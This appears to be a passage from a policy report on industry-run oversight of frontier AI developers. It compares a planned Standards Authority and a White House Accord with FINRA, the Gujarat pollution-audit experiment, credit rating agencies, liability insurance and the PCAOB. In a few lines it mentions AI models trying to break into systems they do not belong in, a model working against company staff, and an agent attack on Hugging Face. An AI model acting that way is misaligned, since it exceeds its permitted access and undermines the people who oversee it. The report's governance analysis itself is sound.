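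In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion. Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and within a day dealers in Microsoft and some other large companies started quoting odd eighths. The gap between buying and selling prices in those shares fell by nearly half.

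After an investigation, the SEC reported in 1996 that the NASD had known about the pricing practice for years and done little about it. Dealers had too much influence over the association, which had been much keener to pursue small firms whose rapid trading cut into the dealers' profits. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealers, who settled and agreed, among other things, to record and check a sample of their traders' phone calls.

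The reforms mainly changed who controlled the association. The NASD moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, gave at least half the seats on its board to people outside the industry, and promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

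These changes removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the association still missed Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that the NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford from several sources and had not followed them up properly.

For AI, the most worrying part of the Nasdaq story may be that exposing the collusion depended on public data. Two academics discovered it from the dealers' quotes, which anyone could see. Most of the comparable evidence about an AI developer, such as its internal test results and its logs of what models do inside the company, stays with the developer, so outsiders would have a much harder time discovering a problem that an industry body chose to overlook.

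### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

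*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

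The planned Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that now does some of this testing, might lack the resources for it.

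Nobody has set out what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules. Certifying auditors would give it some power over the auditors, but not over developers. A body run by developers could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who was too strict with them, yet have no penalty for a developer who ignored the auditor.

People under discussion to lead it included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under President Biden. Candidates for science adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have rare expertise, but either appointment would raise a question about independence, because an auditor-certification scheme would have to evaluate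 METR and the Authority's standards would cover OpenAI.

By early December 2026 there was still no public confirmation of a launch. Meanwhile, the companies were backing other plans. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, but according to The National, the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system.

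### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page of promises. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It creates no organisation, so it has no board or budget of its own. Each company instead promises to set up four layers of checks, which the National Law Review summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by models to get into systems where they don't belong.
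2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that management acts on them.

A filter meant to block help with biological weapons, for example, belongs to the first layer. The internal team, the second layer, would check that the filter runs on every platform. The auditor would test whether those checks could miss a platform, and the committee would make management fix any problems they found. A good second layer might have caught the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms in the first week.

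The upper layers depend on people willing to press management. The signatories did not define "independent", choose a testing method, or specify how the committee must respond to a serious finding. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The companies have no duty to publish the audits, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own account of the results.

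The Accord has no legal force and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no role for the group in enforcing the Accord's promises. The group's first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

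### How much of FINRA the AI arrangements have

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | NASD and the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm | Four AI developers | Would be US-led | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Six companies and the president |
| Funding | Mainly members' fees | Members | Mostly industry | Unclear | No shared budget |
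| Board | More public than industry members | Members' representatives | Unclear | Under discussion | A committee at each company |
| Power to inspect | Yes, backed by law | No | Tests before release | Under discussion | Outside auditors, on terms left open |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No | Could coordinate a slowdown | Not set out | No |
| Duty to publish | Publishes disciplinary actions | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
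| Compulsory membership | Yes | No | Unclear | No law requires it | No |
| Government approves its rules | Yes, for most rules | No | Unclear | No | No |

Of FINRA's features, AI companies have most readily copied its industry funding. The Authority in particular would have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it, and the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, went wrong even with SEC oversight.

### The case for letting the industry go first

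Developers know their models best and can pay for the staff and computing power that serious tests need. If CAISI is as stretched as some members of the working group think, a well-funded industry body could run tests that otherwise wouldn't happen. But the NASD also had expert staff who understood dealers' quotes well, and the SEC still had to force it to act on what they knew. A public body can also borrow industry experts without letting their employers run it.

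Speed is another advantage. The executive order stalled, while the six companies signed the Accord over a single lunch. But setting up a working body takes longer than signing an agreement, and by December, Hassabis's nearly five-month-old proposal had not yet produced one.

The best argument for industry-run bodies is that there may be no federal alternative, since Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Voluntary checks could cover risks that no federal law addresses, and the Accord leaves room to turn its steps into law later. But a new body can also make politicians feel that the problem has been dealt with. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made roughly this complaint about the Authority, 李 reports. There is also some law outside the federal level. In California, experts advising the governor recommended in November that the state, not the companies, set baseline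 standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Too many standards, and too few authors

David Manheim and co-authors argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing more audit standards can do harm if the standards are inconsistent and ignored. They want a standing board that keeps revising audit methods as AI changes, and they look to accounting, aviation and nuclear power for ways to govern the board.

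Some of that proliferation has already begun. The Forum publishes practices, the companies that signed the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Authority would write more. There are also commercial schemes, such as AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. A developer with several standards to choose from can pick the one it already meets. Supporters of the Authority could reply that one central body would solve this problem, and that argument would have merit if people from outside the founding companies had real power on its board.

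Competitors fear that leading companies could use an industry-run body to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As a rival, he has an interest in saying so, but companies have used a private standards body to block a competing product before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. Many local governments used the association's code as law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. A jury found that this broke antitrust law, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

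An AI standard could have a similar effect even if no one packed a meeting. If the Authority required developers to monitor every use of a powerful model, companies that run their models on their own servers could comply, but those that publish their models for anyone to download could not. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but it would also remove the founders' cheapest competitors.

The Authority's planners don't expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, so those developers avoid the cost for now. But the Authority would also decide which models count as frontier models, so they could later be subject to rules they had no part in writing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, raises the same concern about smaller companies. Securities law partly addresses this problem for FINRA, whose rules may not burden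 competition more than the law's purposes require. The SEC checks this before approving each rule.

Government supervision matters even more for a coordinated slowdown. Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, even if they have good reasons. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that SEC oversight protected certain restrictions on mutual fund share sales from an antitrust suit against the NASD and others. An Authority without government oversight could not count on that protection.

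### Promises without penalties

In October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* contrasts their letter with the Accord, which has no formal means of enforcement.

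The Cato Institute argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their promises, because they made those promises in public. The Commission already has the power to act against businesses that deceive the public, and its chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

Legal enforcement is a real threat to a company that promises an outside audit and never commissions one. It is a weak threat to a company that commissions a poor audit, because the government would have to show that the controls were not "robust" or the auditor was not "independent", and the signatories defined neither word. It does not apply to a developer that never signed. Cato also worries that vague duties give officials too much freedom to punish companies they dislike. Clearer wording would help both honest companies and the people checking them.

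### Who counts as independent

The missing definition matters most for the third layer. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes how a company could, under the Accord's terms, hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope, and announce a favourable result. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, and independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate.

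Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Rules of this kind would probably bring her firm business, and they could shut out newer nonprofits that understand AI models better than they understand accreditation. The National Law Review found the same gap, so her criticism does not rest on her word alone. Her remedies need more scrutiny, particularly any that would require auditors to be accredited.

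Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence, because licensing can be slow and can protect established firms. The six companies could still define independence without licensing. At their next meeting, they could agree that auditors may not audit controls they helped to design, and that every audit must disclose what the auditor earns from the company.

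## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Disclosing that an auditor depends on the company does not end that dependence. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor and can hire another one next year, an auditor that reports a serious problem puts its income at risk. Even without a bribe, that risk can lead the auditor to soften the wording of a finding or postpone a test that might go badly.

### What honesty costs the auditor

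In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and will keep the contract for five years if it is lenient, for a total of $10 million. It then finds that the developer's safeguards against helping with biological weapons don't work. If it reports this, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will replace it, so reporting the failure would cost the auditor an average of $5 million in lost fees.

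A lenient auditor also risks being exposed and penalised. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $100 million for the expected loss to outweigh the $5 million gained from leniency. The penalty can include fines, damages and business lost from other clients, but a small auditor would go bankrupt long before losing $100 million.

If a public agency assigns the auditor and the developer cannot remove it, the auditor can issue an adverse report without risking its fees. Having a second team repeat the tests also helps, because it makes a lax audit more likely to be exposed.

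| Arrangement | Chance that honesty costs the contract | Expected loss of fees | Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | 50% | $5m | 5% | $100m |
| Developer chooses, second team repeats some tests | 50% | $5m | 20% | $25m |
| Agency assigns, but developer can lobby it | 5% | $0.5m | 5% | $10m |
| Agency assigns, developer has no say | 0% | $0 | 5% | $0 |

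The last row is too optimistic, because thorough work costs more than superficial work. An assigned auditor on a fixed fee could do very little and keep the money it saved. If it saved $2 million over five years, the penalty would again have to exceed $40 million, so somebody also has to check the auditor's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

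Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that broke pollution limits could lose its electricity supply. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and some auditors had probably never taken the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample.

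The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these plants' business, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
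4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect to be checked. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

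The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing too many particle readings just below the limit.

Plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the weight of extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom shut down plants slightly over the limit, so only the worst polluters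 had much reason to fear an honest report.

Because every plant in the new system got all the changes, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, after falling for a year, which hints that the pay had an effect. But no randomly chosen group went without accuracy pay in the second year, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. Without repeat visits, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. The experiment also ended after two years, before auditors and colleges had much time to start colluding.

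In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second evaluator could put the same virology questions to the same version of a model, with the same settings. But an auditor's judgment about whether a company's staff would notice a model working against them can't be checked by repeating a measurement. In that case, paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for predicting the second team's opinion.

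### Shopping for a rating

Competition between assessors should reward the most accurate one. When the assessed company makes the choice, it can reward the most lenient one instead.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned home loans into bonds needed ratings from agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. The bank paid for the rating, and it could show a planned bond to several agencies, learn what rating each was likely to give, and pay only the agency whose rating it preferred. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year later lost it.

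Lack of skill does not fully explain these ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency where staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than staff who dealt with customers. More competition doesn't seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, those rivals' corporate bond ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

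In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that banks would pay them upfront. That weakened their incentive to promise a good rating in order to get paid, but they still wanted the banks to hire them again.

Before any testing begins, an AI developer could ask three evaluators how they would test for biological risk, then hire the one with the easiest test. The stricter evaluators would never start work, so there would be no suppressed report to find. One remedy would be to require developers to disclose every evaluator they approached and the tests each one proposed.

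### How AI evaluators get their money

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and relies mostly on donations. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute and foundations such as Pew and Packard among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*.

METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes’s quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half its funding. She acknowledged that this created a conflicting incentive.

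Another incentive she mentioned remains, because AI companies give METR free access to models and large amounts of free computing credit, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. A company that resented a report could withdraw both. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for ordinary use, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model from a company that doesn't want to grant it. The company also still chooses its evaluator, even if the evaluator refuses fees. Anthropic designed its own access tiers, and METR is so far the only organization in the top one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

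An auditor's donors can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, alleged that METR relies indirectly on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos reports the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not checked it. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's list of supporters doesn't include him or his foundation, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors are not shown. A more detailed list would help, such as *Funders*, in which Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more.

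Apollo Research asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. Under these rules, Apollo can't earn more for a favorable finding, but it may still want the company to hire it again.

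OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers assessors direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both. It added that some decline the money and that payment never depends on the result. In October 2026, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors for newer, deeper arrangements, and nobody had decided how to fund such groups in the long run, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

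Commercial firms could do more of this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. A firm that large can survive losing a $2 million contract, but it may have other business that depends on the developer and is worth much more than the audit fee. The consultancy Accenture, for example, announced partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025 to help its clients use their models. If either developer hired Accenture as its auditor, a harsh report could endanger that business too.

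### Ties other than money

Evaluators and developers also know one another. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left the company to work at METR.

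Critics also point to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. This argument has some merit, because METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers even with its new funding, and a ban on recruiting from developers would make hiring harder.

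Readers can allow for an evaluator's marriage or former job if they know about it, but a shared outlook is harder to allow for. Evaluators who agree with a company about which risks matter will look hard for those risks and may overlook others. The bias can also work against the company, since an evaluator who expects catastrophe may read too much into an ambiguous test result. Several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, each publishing enough for the others to criticise. The researchers who recently called for standards for evaluators want companies to admit more than one group, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

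Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while METR's team has desks at Anthropic.

### Rotation, pools, assignment and government payment

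Compulsory rotation, which limits how long an auditor can keep a client, is the mildest remedy. In the illustration, a two-year limit would reduce the fees at stake to $4 million and the necessary penalty to $40 million. But Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common, since an auditor known for leniency could always find another plant to audit. Rotation also replaces an auditor just as it is getting to know the company, and few qualified evaluators are available to take over.

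Paying auditors from a pool funded by a levy breaks the direct financial link between a company and its auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to share the cost this way, and Anthropic has also endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The levy would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked the findings could stop paying. With only a handful of contributors, the loss of one would leave a large gap. If the developers' own standards body ran the pool, an evaluator would have to please all of them instead of one. Evaluators would also have to be assigned, or each developer could still choose the most lenient one.

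Random assignment removes that choice, but it works best with many interchangeable auditors, as in Gujarat. If only three groups can assess biological risk, a developer can build friendly ties with all three. It might also object, with some reason, to giving people it had not vetted access to its most sensitive systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI audits.

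Assignment also needs political support. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate certain complex bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission finished its study in 2012 and did not adopt the idea.

Government could pay the auditors or do the work itself. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have federal examiners test models and inspect each covered developer from the start. Private verifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Government examiners don't depend on a developer to renew their contract, but they need a budget, enough specialists and freedom from political pressure. An administration that is eager for AI investment, or that buys the developer's models for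 its own departments, may dislike a bad finding as much as the company does.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers pay. Every developer would have to carry a policy that compensates people harmed by its models. Insurers would examine each developer before setting its premium, and an insurer that did this badly would lose its own money.

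Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million. It puts the chance of a full claim at 1 per cent a year, so it charges $5 million plus its costs. If the true chance is 3 per cent, it should have charged $15 million plus costs, and it loses an average of $10 million a year. An auditor paid by the developer has no such reason to estimate the risk accurately.

However, the insurer doesn't pay for damage above the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $500 million. It therefore has reason to make disasters rarer but little reason to reduce the damage from the worst ones, which are the main reason for auditing frontier developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews cases in which insurers did and did not reduce harm. One condition he considers important is whether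 the insured company is "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for all the damage it could do. Compulsory insurance makes more money available to pay for that damage, but only up to the policy limit.

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless victims can hold them liable. An insurer that never expects to pay claims has no reason to inspect the companies it covers. The insurance proposal therefore conflicts with Ball's liability shield for certified developers.

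Insurers may not want the business either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of AI-related losses that they need to set prices. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents. It also wants the government to prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses that would hit many policyholders at once, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that combines private insurance for nuclear plants with a fund to which all operators contribute.

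Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making them share liability for each other's catastrophes, which might lead them to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, as the nuclear companies did. But this insurer would be another industry-run body, and it would have few members to share a very large loss.

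Another option is the catastrophe bond. Investors put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but they lose the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. Investors would want good information about the developer, but much would depend on how the contract defined the disaster.

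Some advocates of insurance have a stake in it. A post from the Institute for Law & AI describes the many start-ups that help insurers price AI risk, and discloses that its author works for one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The author also asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers from liability.

Insurers would still need people who can test a model, and CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers as well. Insurers could hire these verifiers, and would then have reason to drop one that missed a danger rather than one that reported it. Developers could still look for the insurer with the least demanding examination, so the law would have to set minimum standards for both the examination and the insurance cover.

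## When a few firms hold the audit market: lessons from financial audit

Assigning auditors at random, rotating them or letting insurers hire them helps only if there are several good auditors to choose from. Financial audit has the longest record of what happens when there are not. Financial auditors have held two kinds of monopoly. The law gave one to the whole profession by requiring companies to have their accounts audited and allowing only licensed accountants to do the work. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) hold the other, auditing nearly all the largest companies.

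### Accountants reviewing accountants

A company has to use licensed accountants for its audit even if it distrusts them, so somebody has to discipline the profession. In the United States, accountants long disciplined themselves. They wrote their own auditing standards, and from 1977 their professional institute ran peer reviews, in which one firm examined another's quality controls every three years. The institute also funded the board that supervised the reviews.

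No large audit firm ever failed a peer review. Each reviewer knew that one of its few large rivals would soon review it. Around the end of 2001, within weeks of the energy company Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a passing review.

Peer inspection worked better at INPO because the nuclear companies shared a reputation, whereas a scandal at one audit firm sent its clients to the others. Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested American and Chinese AI labs review each other's models. Such hostile rivals might be less lenient than the accountants were, but they would also be less willing to give each other access.

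### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They knew its accounting was aggressive but thought the fees it paid could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron as a client.

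When the SEC started asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen staff shredded documents. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

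Mergers had already cut the number of large international firms from eight to five as auditors tried to keep pace with their multinational clients, and Andersen's collapse left four. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative arm of Congress, followed 1,085 of Andersen's former clients and found that only 13 per cent moved to firms outside the Big Four, including just one company with more than $5 billion in assets.

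Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Eight equal firms would score 8 × 12.5², or 1,250, and four equal firms 4 × 25², or 2,500. GAO put the audit market at 2,566, at a time when the agencies treated any score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

### A public inspector for auditors

In July 2002 Congress replaced the accountants' self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine or ban them. Only two of its five members may be accountants. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so audit firms cannot withhold it.

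The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the six largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. The figure people watch is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For instance, an auditor might have relied on a client's sales report without testing its data.

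Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest rates, which the board published in August 2026:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| *Big Four combined* | 26% | 20% | 8% |
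| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these rates do not show how many of a firm's audits are bad. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the audit industry group CAQ, points out that a deficiency also does not prove that the company's accounts were wrong; the sales report, for example, may have been accurate even though nobody tested it.

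The 2025 improvement in inspection results may also not reflect better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's combined rate to between 14 and 17 per cent, and puts the odds that the fall from 20 to 8 per cent was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the SEC had by then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and the post suggests, in what it calls speculation, that firms persuaded the board to remove findings from draft reports. Elsewhere, more inspected audits of listed companies have had problems since 2022, according to a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions covered in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

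Outsiders noticed the sudden fall because the board has to publish its results. They can't find out what caused it, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An inspector of AI auditors could avoid this by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after the auditor objected, and why.

Inspection rates also mean little if firms know which audits the inspectors will choose. After poor inspection results, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They reviewed the files for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG admitted this in 2019 and paid the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating in internal training exams. An AI developer or its auditor could similarly use a leaked list of test questions to prepare for an evaluation.

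The board is in a weak position. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that provision. The board has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes the board's plan to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' internal systems. A good system improves every audit, but peer review also concentrated on quality controls, and it passed Andersen. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that the board said in August it would close its office for investors' concerns.

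### Carillion and the British reforms

Britain had its own scandal in January 2018, when the construction and outsourcing company Carillion collapsed. KPMG had audited it for 19 years, and the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), later fined the firm £21 million. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) found that the Big Four did 97 per cent of the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock exchange. Smaller firms audited nine of these companies in 2017.

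About a quarter of 250 recent audit contracts attracted fewer than three bidders, even though companies could in theory choose from the Big Four firms. European rules made companies change their auditor at least every 20 years, which excluded the current firm when the time came. Another firm might be unable to take on the audit because it was advising the company on tax. When one of the Big Four turned down an invitation to bid, the most common reason, in 57 per cent of cases, was that it was doing other work for the company. Smaller firms lost out because they had never audited a company that large, and they couldn't get the experience without winning such a contract.

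As a side effect, the conflict rules give an auditor near the end of its term a reason to stay on good terms with management, because a firm that loses an audit can start selling consulting to the same company. The CMA found that the Big Four typically earned substantial fees this way. An evaluator nearing the end of a fixed term with an AI developer could face the same temptation, unless the rules also ban it from taking other paid work there for a few years afterward.

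The CMA made four main recommendations, with mixed results:

| Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The regulator should supervise the board committees that choose auditors | The FRC issued a standard for these committees in 2023, but never got the stronger legal powers |
| Most FTSE 350 companies should have two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four | Never became law |
| The Big Four should run their audit and consulting businesses separately | The firms agreed to do this without a law |
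| A new regulator should review progress after five years | Parliament never created the new regulator |

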